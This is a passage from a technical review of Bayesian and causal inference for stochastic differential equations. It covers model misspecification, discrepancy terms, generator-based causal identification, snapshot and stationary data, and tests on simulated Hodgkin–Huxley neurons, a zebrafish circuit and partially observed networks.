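Berk (1966) had already found, in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, that the posterior need not converge if two candidates are equally close to the truth. For example, suppose a coin is fair, but an analyst considers only two possibilities, that heads comes up a quarter or three quarters of the time. Each toss multiplies or divides the odds between them by 3. After 10,000 tosses, the numbers of heads and tails typically differ by about 100, so the analyst is virtually certain of one wrong answer. Later tosses will eventually make the analyst just as certain of the other.

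### A cubic force fitted by a straight line

Suppose the true system is

dx = −x³ dt + dW

and the analyst fits the drift −kx. From the likelihood for a continuous record, the long-run log-likelihood per unit of time is

k⟨x⁴⟩ − ½k²⟨x²⟩

where the angle brackets are averages over the true motion. This is largest at k = ⟨x⁴⟩/⟨x²⟩. The true system spends its time at each position in proportion to exp(−x⁴/2), which gives ⟨x²⟩ = 0.478 and ⟨x⁴⟩ = 0.5, so the best k is about 1.05. With a flat prior, the posterior spread is 1/√(T⟨x²⟩), or about 0.014 for a record of 10,000 time units.

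At x = 2, the fitted force is −2.1 and the true force is −8. The record contains little evidence of this error, because the system is further than 2 from the centre for only about 0.2 of the 10,000 time units. The fitted model would spend about 200 times as long there. Gerardos and Ronceray show that, apart from an allowance for overfitting, ranking drifts by likelihood amounts to ranking them by mean squared error along the trajectory, so large errors in rarely visited states have little effect on the ranking. The fitted model is also wrong near the centre. At x = 0.5, its force is about four times the true force. The true slope at the centre is zero, so an analyst who took k for the stiffness of a trap would report 1.05 ± 0.014 instead of 0.

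The error bar is wrong even for the best-fitting k. By a rough calculation, the estimate would vary from record to record by only about 0.009, so the posterior is too wide. In other cases, a posterior can be too narrow. Kleijn and van der Vaart consider a model that assumes a variance of 1 for data with some other variance. If the true standard deviation is 3, the model's 95% interval for the mean contains the true mean only about 49% of the time.

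Bayesian comparison would have revealed the mistake if −x³ had been among the candidates. The log-likelihood of −x³ exceeds that of the best straight line by about 0.097 per unit of time on average, which gives odds of very roughly 16,000 to 1 in its favour after 100 time units.

### Ways for the form to be wrong

Sale and colleagues divide structural uncertainty into four kinds:

- The drift may have the wrong functional form, like the straight line above.
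- A state variable may be missing, as it would be if a model of the Finnish rodents left out the weasels.
- The type of dynamics may be wrong. A model may ignore an outside force, a delay or memory, or it may treat a noisy system as deterministic.
- The observation model may be wrong, as when an experimenter ignores the camera's motion blur.

They argue that nobody can settle such questions using only one model, even with more data. That is right about the posterior, but more data can still show that a model is wrong, provided the analyst compares the model with something other than its own best fit.

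### Adding a term for the model's error

One defence is to include the error in the model. O'Hagan (2016), in *UQ and Inverting Imperfect Models*, illustrates it with a simple machine that turns effort x into work. The model says that work is βx. In reality friction reduces it to 0.65x/(1 + 0.05x), so the true β, the efficiency at very low effort, is 0.65. Fitting the straight line to simulated noisy measurements gave these estimates, with posterior spreads in brackets:

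| Range of effort | 11 measurements | 91 measurements | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 to 2 | 0.549 (0.063) | 0.611 (0.021) | 0.605 |
| 0.1 to 4 | 0.562 (0.029) | 0.571 (0.012) | 0.565 |
| 2 to 6 | 0.533 (0.023) | 0.528 (0.007) | 0.529 |

In the last row, the truth is 5 posterior spreads from the estimate with 11 measurements and 17 with 91.

Brynjarsdottir and O'Hagan (2014), in *Learning about Physical Parameters*, added an unknown smooth function δ(x), called the *discrepancy*, modelling work as βx + δ(x). They gave δ a Gaussian-process prior, which spreads probability over smooth curves centred on zero. Predictions within the range of the data became accurate and improved with more data. The posterior for β became much wider and no longer narrowed around a wrong value, but it still missed 0.65. Data on efforts up to 4 did little to improve predictions at an effort of 6.

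For any β, some δ makes the sum match reality exactly, which is the same problem as with the production and decay rates in the previous section. Brynjarsdottir and O'Hagan recovered the true β only with realistic prior knowledge of the discrepancy. In O'Hagan's version, δ and its slope are zero at zero effort, and δ falls as effort rises. For the cubic force, the equivalent assumption would be that the discrepancy has no slope at the centre. This forces k to its true value of 0, but an analyst who knew the slope was zero would already know a good deal about the missing physics.

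*Model Error Embedding with Orthogonal Gaussian Processes* (2026) favours a different remedy, which allows only discrepancies that changes in the parameters could not reproduce. This gives a definite answer, but in the cubic example it would again be the best-fitting k of 1.05 if positions were weighted by the time spent at each.

Another option is to keep the simple model and widen its error bars. *True and Pseudo-True Parameters* (Andrews, Barnhard and Carlson, 2026) studies economic models that place more constraints on the data than they have parameters. It shows that treating the best-fitting value as the true one amounts to assuming that the model's error is negligible, and that small changes to this assumption can undo the result. The paper proposes intervals that are centred on the best-fitting value and widen as the model fits worse. On average, these intervals contain the true value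 as often as they should if errors of a given size are equally likely in every direction. The machine doesn't meet that condition, because friction can only reduce the work.

### Simulated replicas and new conditions

An analyst can also simulate many records from the fitted model and compare them with the real one. In the cubic example, the variance would match almost perfectly, because the best k is the one that reproduces it, so comparing variances would never show that the straight line is wrong. The *kurtosis*, ⟨x⁴⟩/⟨x²⟩², which reflects how often extreme values occur, would reveal the error at once, since it would be about 2.19 in the real record and 3.00 in the simulated ones, give or take 0.03.

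The leftover kicks can be checked in a similar way. According to *Varying-coefficient stochastic differential equations with applications in ecology* (2020), the scaled kicks should be independent and follow a standard normal distribution if the model is right. With steps of 0.01, however, the error in the force at x = 0.5 shifts each scaled kick by only 0.04, which is too small to see in a plot of individual kicks. Averaging the kicks separately for each region of x would reveal it. A failed check shows that something is wrong with the model, but several of the four kinds of error could cause the same failure.

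Tests under new conditions are more demanding. Making the noise in the cubic system four times as intense would double the best-fitting k to 2.09, whereas k would stay the same in a truly linear system. Another test is to release the system from x = 2. After 0.1 time units it would be near 1.5 on average, but the linear model predicts 1.8. Noise would scatter the results of single releases by about 0.3, so a few dozen releases should be enough to tell the two apart.

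O'Hagan's other example, an object that warms in a hot medium and then cools with it, shows what can go wrong without such a test. A wrong cooling law, fitted to 91 measurements from the early part of the warming, gave a peak temperature of 19.4 ± 1.6, when the true peak was 12.2. Measurements around the peak would have revealed the error, but a law that matched them might still fail for a different object or medium.

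## From fitted equations to causes

An equation of motion describes how a system behaves when left alone, and it becomes a causal claim when it also predicts how the system would behave if someone intervened. The usual way to make that prediction is to replace one variable's equation, leave the others unchanged, and work out the new motion.

### Replacing one equation

Boeken and Mooij (2026), in *Causal Graphs, Markov Properties and Do-calculus for Stochastic Differential Equations*, illustrate the procedure with the repressilator, a ring of three genes in the bacterium *E. coli*. The protein of lacI suppresses tetR, the protein of tetR suppresses cI, and the protein of cI suppresses lacI. With M for a gene's messenger RNA, P for its protein and Q for the protein that suppresses it, each gene obeys

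dM = (a/(1 + Qⁿ) + a₀ − M) dt + σ dW

dP = b(M − P) dt + σ dW′

We model a knockout of lacI by deleting the equation for its messenger RNA, setting that quantity to zero, and leaving the other equations unchanged. The lacI protein then decays and stops suppressing tetR, so tetR rises and suppresses cI. The model also includes a fourth gene, GFP, which tetR suppresses. The level of GFP is correlated with the levels of the other genes, but knocking it out would not affect them. Boeken and Mooij prove the general rule that, if we draw an arrow from each variable to every variable whose equation contains it, one variable can affect another only if a chain of arrows leads from the first to the second.

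The causal arrows depend on how the equations are written, and a passive record may not show which form is correct. Suppose a bead obeys dx = −x dt + dW, and a gauge always shows g = 2x. The equation dx = −(g/2) dt + dW would fit every recording equally well. But if someone jams the gauge's needle at zero, the bead carries on as before in the first model, while in the second it loses its restoring force and wanders off. Peters, Bauer and Pfister (2020), in *Causal models for dynamical systems*, call such models observationally equivalent but not interventionally equivalent.

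### Why the generator is enough

One might conclude that fitted equations never reveal the effects of interventions. Sokol and Hansen (2013), in *Causal Interpretation of Stochastic Differential Equations*, show that the situation is often better than that. Their result concerns the *generator*, which gives the expected rate of change of any smooth function f of the state:

(Lf)(x) = lim E[f(xₜ₊ₛ) − f(xₜ) | xₜ = x] / s, as s → 0

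For one variable with drift b and diffusion D, this works out as

Lf = b(x) f′(x) + ½ D(x) f″(x)

Applying the generator to f(x) = x gives the drift, and applying it to f(x) = x² then gives the diffusion. For ordinary white noise, the generator therefore contains the same information as the drift and the diffusion matrix.

Sokol and Hansen prove that if two systems have the same generator and the same distribution of starting states, they respond identically to any intervention that sets a variable to a constant or to a function of the other variables. The functions involved must be reasonably smooth. The reason is easiest to see over a short time step h, in which the state moves by a random amount with mean hb and covariance hD. To hold one variable fixed, we insert its new value into b and D and drop its row. The result depends only on b and D, so two systems that share them respond identically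 at every step, and this remains true as h shrinks to zero.

This holds even when the noise is wired differently. Sokol and Hansen construct two systems without drift, driven by independent noise sources W₁ and W₂. When x₁ = 3 and x₂ = 4, the kicks are:

| System | Kick to x₁ | Kick to x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| A | 3 dW₁ | 3.2 dW₁ − 2.4 dW₂ |
| B | 1.8 dW₁ + 2.4 dW₂ | 4 dW₂ |

In both systems the kicks have variances of 9 and 16 and a covariance of 9.6 per unit of time. The same agreement holds at every other state, so the systems produce the same distribution of paths. Yet x₁ appears in the equation for x₂ only in system A, and x₂ appears in the equation for x₁ only in system B, so the arrows point in opposite directions. If we hold x₂ at a value ζ, the variance of the kicks to x₁ is x₁² in system A. In system B it is

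(x₁⁴ + x₁²ζ²)/(x₁² + ζ²) = x₁²

The intervention has the same effect in both. Sokol and Hansen expect such differences in the arrows to be rare, but they have not proved it.

The wiring does matter for questions about a single occasion. If x₂ had been 0 instead of 4 at the moment in the table, the kick to x₁ in system A would still have been 3 dW₁. In system B it would have changed from 1.8 dW₁ + 2.4 dW₂ to 3 dW₁, so x₁ would have gone somewhere else. The generator determines how x₁ would behave on average over many repetitions, but not whether this particular path would have been different. An investigator who wants to know why an AI system failed on one occasion is asking about a particular path.

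The theorem also covers only interventions on variables that appear in the equations. It doesn't cover turning up the laser that traps the bead, for example, because no variable in the bead's equation stands for the laser.

Finally, the generator has to be known at the states that the intervention creates. In the jammed gauge example it isn't, because the record contains only states with g = 2x. Sokol and Hansen note that the data determine the generator if the system can get from any state to any region of the state space. Even then, a real record may contain few visits to the states that the intervention creates.

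### What has to be true of the system

Sokol and Hansen's definition assumes that the intervention doesn't change the noise. They point out that this assumption is generally impossible to test statistically. In a standard model of investment, for example, an investor's choice of portfolio doesn't affect the random movements of the price, which is reasonable unless the investor is large enough to move the market.

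They also give an example in which the definition fails. Let x₁ be a pure random walk, and let x₂ be a meter that always shows x₁². The rules of calculus for noisy paths give

dx₂ = dt + 2x₁ dW

If someone holds x₁ at 3, the meter should read 9 and stay there. The standard procedure instead gives dx₂ = dt + 6 dW, a reading that drifts upwards and jitters. The kicks reach the meter only through x₁, so holding x₁ fixed should stop them from affecting it, but the equation still includes them as a separate influence. Boeken and Mooij's framework can include x₂ = x₁² as its own equation, which gives the correct answer, but the analyst has to know that the meter works this way.

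The equations must also be separate enough to change one at a time. Peters and colleagues use the standard model of prey N and predators P:

dN/dt = k₁N − k₂NP

dP/dt = k₂NP − k₃P

Changing the prey's birth rate k₁ alters only the first equation, but changing k₂ alters both, because the same event removes a prey animal and adds a predator. With their values of k₁ = 0.1 and k₂ = k₃ = 0.05, the averages over a cycle are k₃/k₂ = 1 for prey and k₁/k₂ = 2 for predators. Doubling k₂ halves both averages. An analyst who doubled it only in the predators' equation would predict the correct average for prey but twice the correct average for predators. In this system, the reactions are the units that an experimenter can change separately, and a fitted pair of equations doesn't show which terms come from the same reaction.

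Slow sampling creates a different problem. Take a chain in which x drives y and y drives z:

dx = −x dt + dW₁

dy = (x − y) dt + dW₂

dz = (y − z) dt + dW₃

After an interval h, the expected value of z is e^(−h)(z + hy + ½h²x). The coefficient of x is only 5% of the coefficient of y when readings are 0.1 time units apart, but equals it when they are 2 units apart. At that wider spacing, a model that predicts each reading from the one before would show x acting on z directly, as strongly as y does. It would also wrongly predict that x still affects z when someone holds y fixed. Boeken and Mooij warn about such distortions when analysts read discrete-time models causally. Fitting the continuous-time equations avoids this distortion, provided the readings are close enough together to rule out faster rotations that would produce the same readings.

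### Hidden common causes

An unrecorded common cause can do little or great harm, depending on how long it lasts. If the same white noise drives two variables, the fitted drift is still correct, and the variables' noise terms are correlated. The generator includes that correlation, so predictions of an intervention's effects remain correct as long as the intervention doesn't change the noise.

A hidden cause that persists contaminates the drift. Consider

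du = −u dt + 2 dW₀

dx = (u − x) dt + dW₁

dy = (u − y) dt + dW₂

where only x and y are recorded and neither influences the other. Given their present values, the best estimate of u is 0.4(x + y). An analyst who fits a drift in x and y alone will therefore find, with enough data,

dx = (−0.6x + 0.4y) dt + noise

dy = (0.4x − 0.6y) dt + noise

The fitted model predicts that if someone holds x at 3, y will settle around 2, but y will actually settle around 0. A longer record only makes the analyst more confident in the 0.4. Because u changes slowly, the leftover kicks would be correlated over time, so checking them could reveal that the model was missing something.

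The same distinction arises in *Observable Neural ODEs for Identifiable Causal Forecasting in Continuous Time* (2026), which estimates the effects of treatments. Its main derivation allows hidden disturbances that affect both the treatment and the outcome, provided they are independent from one moment to the next. If the disturbances persist, the outcome can still depend on the course of treatment in ways the model's state doesn't capture, and the derivation fails.

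Data from several experiments can expose a false cause. Peters and colleagues point out that if none of the experiments acts directly on y, the equation for y in terms of its true causes should be the same in all of them. The fitted equation in the example above changes. When an experimenter holds x at chosen values, the coefficient of x in the fitted equation for y drops from 0.4 to zero, and the coefficient of y changes from −0.6 to −0.33. The same researchers built a method on this idea that ranks models by how well they predict and how little they change between experiments. On data from a large metabolic network, the models it chose predicted unseen experiments better. According to *Learning stable and predictive structures in kinetic systems* (2018), only the true set of causes passes the test if the experiments are informative enough, but false causes would also pass if the experiments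 hardly disturbed the system.

### Following individual paths

Even if the assumptions hold and every variable is recorded, what we can establish depends on whether the data follow individuals over time. The earlier example of two variables that circle around zero shows the differences. Their drift matrix is A = [−α, −ω; ω, −α], where α is the damping and ω the speed of rotation, and both variables receive independent kicks of strength D. If ω is zero, neither variable influences the other.

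With full trajectories, an analyst can compare x₁ now with x₂ a time h later. Once the system has settled, their correlation is e^(−αh) sin ωh, from which the analyst can work out both the speed and the direction of rotation if h is short. For linear systems in general, the covariance between two times is e^(Ah)V, where A is the drift matrix and V is the covariance at the earlier time. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Generator Identification for Linear SDEs with Additive and Multiplicative Noise*, study repeated runs from one known starting state. They show that the distribution of the paths determines the generator except for special combinations of drift, noise and starting state. By Sokol and Hansen's theorem, the distribution then also determines the effects of interventions.

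Sokol and Hansen suggest applying the theorem to yeast, so that biologists could use measurements of undisturbed cells to predict the effect of knocking out a gene. A linear model of the 5,361 genes in their example would have about 29 million coefficients in its drift matrix, so the theorem is far from a practical method.

A different approach assumes no form for the equations and tests whether the future of one variable is independent of the past of another, given the rest. *Signature Kernel Conditional Independence Tests in Causal Discovery for Stochastic Processes* (2024) shows that such tests can recover all the arrows if the only feedback loops are variables' effects on themselves. It also proves that these tests cannot recover the full graph if there are loops between variables, as in the rotating pair. Linearity is a strong assumption, but it makes feedback identifiable.

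### Snapshots at several times

Biologists often can't follow a single cell over time, because measuring which of its genes are active destroys it. They can measure one batch of cells today and another tomorrow, which gives the distribution of gene activity at each time but not the path of any cell.

This loses information about rotation. If the rotating pair has no damping, D is 1 and every cell starts at the origin, then after a time t the cells form a circular Gaussian cloud with variance t in each direction, whether or not they are rotating. If the cells instead started in a cluster to one side, the cluster would circle the origin with rotation and stay in place without it.

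*Identifying Drift, Diffusion, and Causal Structure from Temporal Snapshots* (Guan, Janssen and colleagues, 2024) proves that this kind of symmetry is the only obstacle for linear systems with constant noise. If the starting distribution lacks a generalised rotational symmetry, the distributions at all later times determine both the drift and the diffusion matrix. Every Gaussian centred on zero has the symmetry, so a natural-looking starting distribution can leave some coefficients unrecoverable. Even then, those coefficients form a set of measure zero, so coefficients drawn at random from a continuous range have zero probability of being among them.

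That offers limited reassurance, because real systems can have exact symmetries for physical reasons, and a nearly symmetric system would need a great deal of data. The theorem also assumes continuous observation, because snapshots at regular intervals are open to aliasing, as are readings of a single path.

Their algorithm, APPEX, estimates the missing paths and the equations in turn. It starts with no drift and equal noise in every direction, then repeats two steps:

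1. It links the points in each snapshot to those in the next, in the way most plausible under the current equations, which gives a set of possible paths.
2. It fits the drift to those paths, and then estimates the diffusion from the leftover kicks.

Earlier methods generally assumed that the diffusion was known. In simulations, APPEX was much more accurate than Waddington-OT, a widely used method for linking snapshots. It could also recover the arrows when hidden noise sources disturbed several variables at once. A hidden cause that persisted over time, like u above, would violate the assumptions of the model that APPEX fits.

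### One stationary distribution

The poorest data come from a system that has already settled, observed without regard to time. For a linear system, the covariance matrix Σ then satisfies the *Lyapunov equation*

AΣ + ΣAᵀ = −D

where D is now the diffusion matrix. For the rotating pair, the solution is a circular cloud with variance D/(2α) in each direction. To check this, put Σ = (D/2α)I, where I is the identity matrix. The left-hand side becomes (D/2α)(A + Aᵀ). The ω in one corner of A cancels the −ω in the other, which leaves −2α on the diagonal and gives −DI, as required.

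The speed of rotation, ω, does not affect this distribution, but it does change the effects of interventions. If someone holds x₁ at 1, x₂ settles around ω/α. With α = 0.5, that is 2 when ω = 1, zero when ω = 0, and −2 when ω = −1. Even unlimited samples from this distribution are therefore compatible with an effect of any size in either direction.

Another ambiguity affects every settled linear system. Multiplying both A and D by the same positive number leaves Σ unchanged, so the analyst can't infer from the data how fast the system runs. In *Sign Identifiability of Causal Effects in Stationary Stochastic Dynamical Systems*, van Seeventer and Salehkaleybar (2026) therefore ask when the data still determine whether an effect is positive or negative. They assume that each variable receives its own independent noise and that the analyst already knows which variables influence which.

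In the simplest case, x influences y with strength β and nothing else connects them. The Lyapunov equation gives

cov(x, y) = β var(x)/(dₓ + d_y)

where dₓ and d_y are the damping rates. These are positive, so the effect has the same sign as the covariance. If a third variable influences both x and y, the sign may be lost. Even with that variable on record, the data determined the sign in only 44% of 1,000 randomly generated systems. If it is hidden, they never do, because any data that a positive effect could produce could also come from a negative one.

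An *instrument* can restore the sign. This is a variable z that influences x, affects y only through x, and has no connection with the hidden cause. The Lyapunov equation then gives

β cov(z, x) = (d_z + d_y) cov(z, y)

and the hidden cause has disappeared. If y doesn't act back on x, both damping rates are positive, and the effect of x on y is positive when the two covariances have the same sign.

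With two instruments, an analyst can find the size of the effect as well, provided the noise strengths are known. The damping rate of each instrument is then its noise strength divided by twice its variance. Write ρ₁ and ρ₂ for the ratio cov(z, x)/cov(z, y) for each instrument, and d₁ and d₂ for their damping rates. Subtracting one equation from the other eliminates the unknown d_y:

β = (d₁ − d₂)/(ρ₁ − ρ₂)

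The instruments must have different damping rates, or this becomes zero divided by zero. The result is the simplest case of a theorem in *Identifiability from Stationary Covariance in Linear SDEs with Reciprocal Interactions* (Garcez Vicente and Salehkaleybar, 2026). The theorem allows any number of hidden causes and allows x and y to influence each other, as long as no hidden cause of y is correlated with the instruments.

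The same paper shows that two-way influence like that of the rotating pair can be recovered, for almost all values of the coefficients, if the pairs don't overlap and each pair has its own neighbour that is linked to only one of the two variables and has no two-way links itself. This again requires knowing the noise strengths and the pattern of influences. An investigator trying to discover a mechanism doesn't know that pattern, so these theorems are most useful for measuring the strength of links that other evidence has already established.

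### How many interventions are needed

Pushing the system can supply what the settled distribution lacks. Add a constant push of 1 to the equation for x₁ in the rotating pair and wait for the system to settle again. The averages of x₁ and x₂ shift by

α/(α² + ω²) and ω/(α² + ω²)

With α = 0.5, the shifts are 0.4 and 0.8 if ω = 1, but 2 and 0 if ω = 0. One push of known size is enough to determine both the damping α and the rotation ω.

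In *Towards Identifiability of Interventional Stochastic Differential Equations*, Zweig, Lin and colleagues (2025) ask how many such pushes are needed to identify a large system. They study linear systems in which n variables influence one another only through a smaller number r of combined signals, as when a few groups of genes control thousands of others. The analyst knows the pushes and each variable's rate of decay, but sees only the distribution the system settles into after each push. If the pushes are in random directions, r of them are almost always enough to determine the equations, but r − 2 are too few, however many samples the analyst takes after each. For 1,000 variables and 10 signals, 10 pushes would almost always be enough, but 8 would not.

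Badly chosen pushes can be far less informative, because pushes in some directions barely involve the interactions. In the worst case the analyst needs at least n − r pushes, or 990 in this example. A system without noise also requires at least this many, even if the pushes are random, because each push shows only where the system comes to rest. In a noisy system, the correlations between the fluctuations also carry information about the couplings.

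For nonlinear systems, Zweig and colleagues show that a number of pushes proportional to r² is enough when the noise is weak. Their proof requires the system to have a single resting point after every push, so it doesn't cover systems with several stable regimes. In those systems, a push might move the system into another regime or leave that regime undiscovered.

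## Tests on simulated systems whose mechanism is known

The theorems about causes assume ideal data and the right class of model. To find out what happens in practice, researchers can simulate a system whose mechanism they know, fit a model without using that knowledge, and compare the model with the mechanism. Four studies have done this with simulated nerve cells and brain circuits. Two used no Bayesian inference and the other two used it only in part, so the studies test whether such data can identify a mechanism more than they test how well Bayesian methods find it.

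### A nerve cell with three hidden gates

In 1952 Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley explained the electrical pulses in a squid's nerve fibre with three quantities that they could not observe directly. These *gates*, called n, m and h, take values between 0 and 1 and control how easily potassium and sodium cross the cell's membrane. The current through the membrane depends on the gates and the voltage V:

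I = 120 m³h (V − 50) + 36 n⁴ (V + 77) + 0.3 (V + 54.4)

Each gate moves towards a target that depends on the voltage. For m, the fastest of the three,

dm/dt = (m∞ − m)/τ

where the target m∞ and the time constant τ both change with V.

Zang and colleagues simulated 2,600 trajectories of this model. In some, they injected a chosen current and recorded the voltage. In the others, they held the voltage at chosen values and recorded the current, a technique called voltage clamp. They then trained neural networks to predict the next 20 milliseconds of the record from the previous 15. Like the simulated model, the main network design had hidden variables that lay between 0 and 1 and relaxed at rates that depended on voltage. But the design did not include the number of gates, the powers in the current formula or the true rates.

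The prediction error fell from 0.632 of the standard deviation of the recorded responses with one hidden variable to 0.552 with two and 0.455 with three. At three, the differences between training runs also nearly vanished, which suggests that three variables were needed. The predictions were good only under voltage clamp, where the error was 0.154. When current was injected, the error was 0.755, and the networks got the number of voltage spikes right in 32% of test windows.

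To test whether the hidden variables contained the gates, the team fitted a formula, called a chart, that converts the hidden variables and the voltage into values of n, m and h. The team fitted the chart to the true gate values, which had not been used in training. With three hidden variables, the chart's average R² was 0.995 on the kinds of stimulation used in training, but 0.378 on new kinds, such as a slow ramp in the current. With six hidden variables, it was 0.841 on the new kinds.

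The score of 0.995 is less impressive than it looks. In one comparison, a network with a single hidden variable scored 0.937, because the gates vary together and the voltage alone predicts much of their behaviour. Under voltage clamp, a formula that used only the voltage predicted m with an R² of 0.976. The hidden variables still removed 67% to 77% of the remaining squared error.

The last test compared the learned equations of motion with the Hodgkin–Huxley equations, using the chain rule to convert the learned rates of change of the hidden variables into rates of change of the decoded gates. The table gives the results for m at 39,616 points under voltage clamp, alongside the broader scores.

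| Hidden variables | Prediction error | R² for gates, new stimulation | R² for m | R² for the rate of change of m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.455 | 0.378 | 0.992 | 0.271 |
| 5 | 0.404 | 0.806 | 0.994 | 0.303 |
| 6 | 0.395 | 0.841 | 0.994 | 0.109 |

Prediction and decoding both improved with more variables, but the equation for m did not.

The team split the error in the rate exactly into two parts. Write m̂ for the decoded gate and r̂ for its learned rate of change. Then

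r̂ − (m∞ − m)/τ = [r̂ − (m∞ − m̂)/τ] − (m̂ − m)/τ

The left side is the total error. The term in square brackets is the difference between the learned rate and the rate given by the true equation when both use the decoded value of the gate. The last term is the decoding error divided by the time constant. If the decoded value is too high by 0.02, this term is 0.004 per millisecond for a gate with a time constant of 5 milliseconds, but 0.2 per millisecond for one with a time constant of 0.1 milliseconds. The same decoding error therefore matters much more for fast gates. The bracketed term and the last term can also cancel, so a small total error doesn't guarantee that either is small.

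The networks with three hidden variables learned roughly the right equations for the slow gates, n and h, but a wrong one for the fast gate, m. Zang and colleagues started the learned equations and the true ones from the same decoded gates and compared the changes over the next 0.1 milliseconds. The R² was 0.91 for n, 0.73 for h and 0.14 for m. This counts against attributing the networks' errors mainly to slightly wrong starting values, although in one analysis the amplified decoding error was about three times the size of the rest of the error.

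When the team disguised the true gates with known, reversible formulas and ran the same analysis, the rate of m scored 0.995 with a linear disguise and 0.970 with a nonlinear one, so the test itself was not at fault. The problem also occurred in more than one design. The best predictor the team tried, a general-purpose sequence model, decoded m with an R² of 0.993 but scored only 0.406 on the rate of m.

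A likely reason is that m follows the voltage so quickly that its exact speed hardly affects the current. In the half of the samples where m's time constant was below 0.16 milliseconds, the learned rates were almost uncorrelated with the true ones. In the slower half, the correlation was about 0.75. In networks with six hidden variables, recording twice as often raised the score for the rate of m only from 0.05 to 0.09.

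The networks also did not show how many kinds of channel the cell has. The true current has two gated terms, one for sodium and one for potassium. Networks with two gated terms and networks with five predicted almost equally well, with errors of 0.341 and 0.329, and recovered the gates with similar accuracy. Of the four levels, the study partly achieved prediction, recovered the hidden states under familiar stimulation, recovered the equations of motion for the slow gates only, and did not recover the mechanism.

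### A simulated fish and a shortcut

*Discovering Mechanistic Models of Neural Activity* (Lueckmann, Jain and Januszewski, 2026) reports a test on a simulated young zebrafish, with every relevant variable recorded. The fish turns and swims to follow moving patterns. Its brain circuit has 36 units. Eight receive signals from the eyes and hold their activity for a while. They drive a second layer of 24 units, which have no memory and no connections among themselves. The last four units accumulate the second layer's activity over time and control swimming and turning.

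The team recorded 400,000 samples, a millisecond apart, while the fish watched four moving patterns. A language model then wrote and revised programs to predict the circuit's activity, and an automated search kept building on those with the lowest error. The team trained the programs on three patterns and tested them on the fourth. The programs' inputs included the visual signals and whether the fish was swimming. Given those inputs, the circuit was deterministic, so neither hidden variables nor noise could explain a failure.

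The team ran the search twice, once without any description of the circuit and once with its wiring pattern. To compare the results with the real circuit, they calculated how much a small change in each unit would alter every unit a moment later. The interaction error below is the overall difference between these effects in the program and in the circuit. Activity runs from 0 to 1.

| | Best program, no wiring | Best program, wiring given | Median of top 50, no wiring | Median of top 50, wiring given |
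|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction error, familiar patterns | 0.00005 | 0.00001 | 0.00009 | 0.00004 |
| Prediction error, new pattern | 0.140 | 0.0003 | 0.008 | 0.0003 |
| Interaction error | 8.33 | 0.26 | 7.58 | 0.34 |
| Error in recovery from a push, at rest | 0.27 | 0.04 | 0.14 | 0.03 |

The best program without the wiring was nearly perfect on familiar patterns but poor on the new one. It predicted the second layer largely from that layer's own previous activity, as if its units were connected to one another.

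Fitting the recordings did little to prevent this. Activity changes only slightly in a millisecond, so the last value predicts the next one well. In the true circuit, the second layer's activity is also an exact function of the first layer's at the same moment, so the recordings never show one changing without the matching change in the other. The gauge that always showed twice the bead's position caused the same difficulty. Only changing one layer alone would distinguish the explanations, and the interaction error measures the effect of such changes.

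In Lueckmann and colleagues' results, many programs predicted the new pattern fairly well with the wrong interactions. Among the 50 best programs without the wiring, the median error on the new pattern was 17 times smaller than the top program's, but the median interaction error was nearly as large as the top program's. This gives some reason to doubt their suggestion that accurate predictions for new patterns are strong evidence of the right mechanism.

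The program that was given the wiring recovered which connections excite and which inhibit, along with their relative strengths. This is a real result, because the description it was given contained neither signs nor strengths. But the description did divide the units into their three groups, match each first-layer unit to its visual signal, and state that the second layer does not depend on its own past. The program avoided false connections within that layer because it had been told there were none. The search achieved prediction and recovered the equations of motion, but the researchers supplied much of the mechanism.

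The team also ran the circuit's true equations without the visual signals. The circuit falls silent without input, so the predictions were worse than repeating the last observed value. An investigator who lacked data on that input and compared models by prediction error would have rejected the true equations. Zang and colleagues saw a related effect when they compared two versions of an equation-finding method, one of which was not given the experimenter's command. Both decoded the gates equally well, but the R² for rates of change under voltage clamp was −0.12 without the command and 0.63 with it.

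### Recording one neuron in twenty

Neuroscientists usually record only a small fraction of a circuit's neurons. Qian, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2024), in *Partial observation can induce mechanistic mismatches in data-constrained models of neural dynamics*, tested the consequences with two simulated circuits that keep a running total of an input. Both obey

τ dz/dt = −z + Jz + bu

where z is the activity of all the neurons, J the connections between them, u the input and b the way it enters.

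The first circuit is a *line attractor*. Feedback exactly balances the decay of one pattern of activity, so the pattern stays at whatever level the input has pushed it to. The second is a chain in which each stage excites the next and none sustains itself. It retains an input only while the signal travels along the chain, which takes a time roughly proportional to the number of stages.

The researchers recorded 5% of the neurons in each circuit and knew the input. To each circuit's recordings they fitted a linear model with five hidden variables, using variational inference, which approximates a Bayesian posterior with a simpler distribution. Both models reproduced the recorded activity well, and both appeared to be line attractors, because one pattern of activity faded at least 64 times more slowly than any other. This was correct for the first circuit, although its model underestimated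 how long the pattern lasted. It was wrong for the chain, which has no slowly fading pattern.

Qian and colleagues explain that a model with few variables cannot imitate a long chain. If each variable on its own loses a signal as quickly as a real neuron does, a chain of five holds the signal only briefly, so the model can hold it for long only through feedback.

The effect appears even in a chain of two neurons. Suppose

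dz₁ = −z₁ dt + dW₁

dz₂ = (4z₁ − z₂) dt + dW₂

and an analyst records only z₂. When z₂ is high, z₁ is usually high as well and is still pushing it up. On average z₁ is about 0.22 times z₂, so the push cancels eight ninths of the decay. With an endless record, a one-variable fit gives

dz₂ = −(z₂/9) dt + dW

Each neuron's activity decays with a time constant of 1, but the fitted neuron has a time constant of 9. The fit still reproduces the variance of z₂ exactly, at 4.5. An analyst could detect the error by comparing readings 3 time units apart, whose correlation is 0.18 in the real record and 0.72 in the fitted model. Setting z₂ to 1 without disturbing z₁, then releasing it, would also expose the error, because the average of z₂ after one time unit would be 0.37, while the fitted equation predicts 0.89.

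For circuits driven by noise, Qian and colleagues calculated the peak of the posterior under a Gaussian prior and found the same distortion, which persisted even with unlimited data. Circuits with symmetric connections did not produce false attractors. An analyst who finds an attractor in a fitted model cannot tell whether the circuit really has one or is some kind of chain. In nonlinear circuits, partial recording could also create false resting points and false oscillations. These fits matched the recorded neurons, so they reached the level of prediction, but for the chain they got both the equations and the mechanism wrong. Bayesian inference did not prevent this because the posterior covered only small models and the true circuit was large.

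### Stimulating the hidden variables

Tolle and colleagues obtained much better recovery by stimulating the hidden variables themselves. In slightly adapted notation, their model is

xₜ₊₁ = mₜ ⊙ g(xₜ) + Buₜ + εₜ

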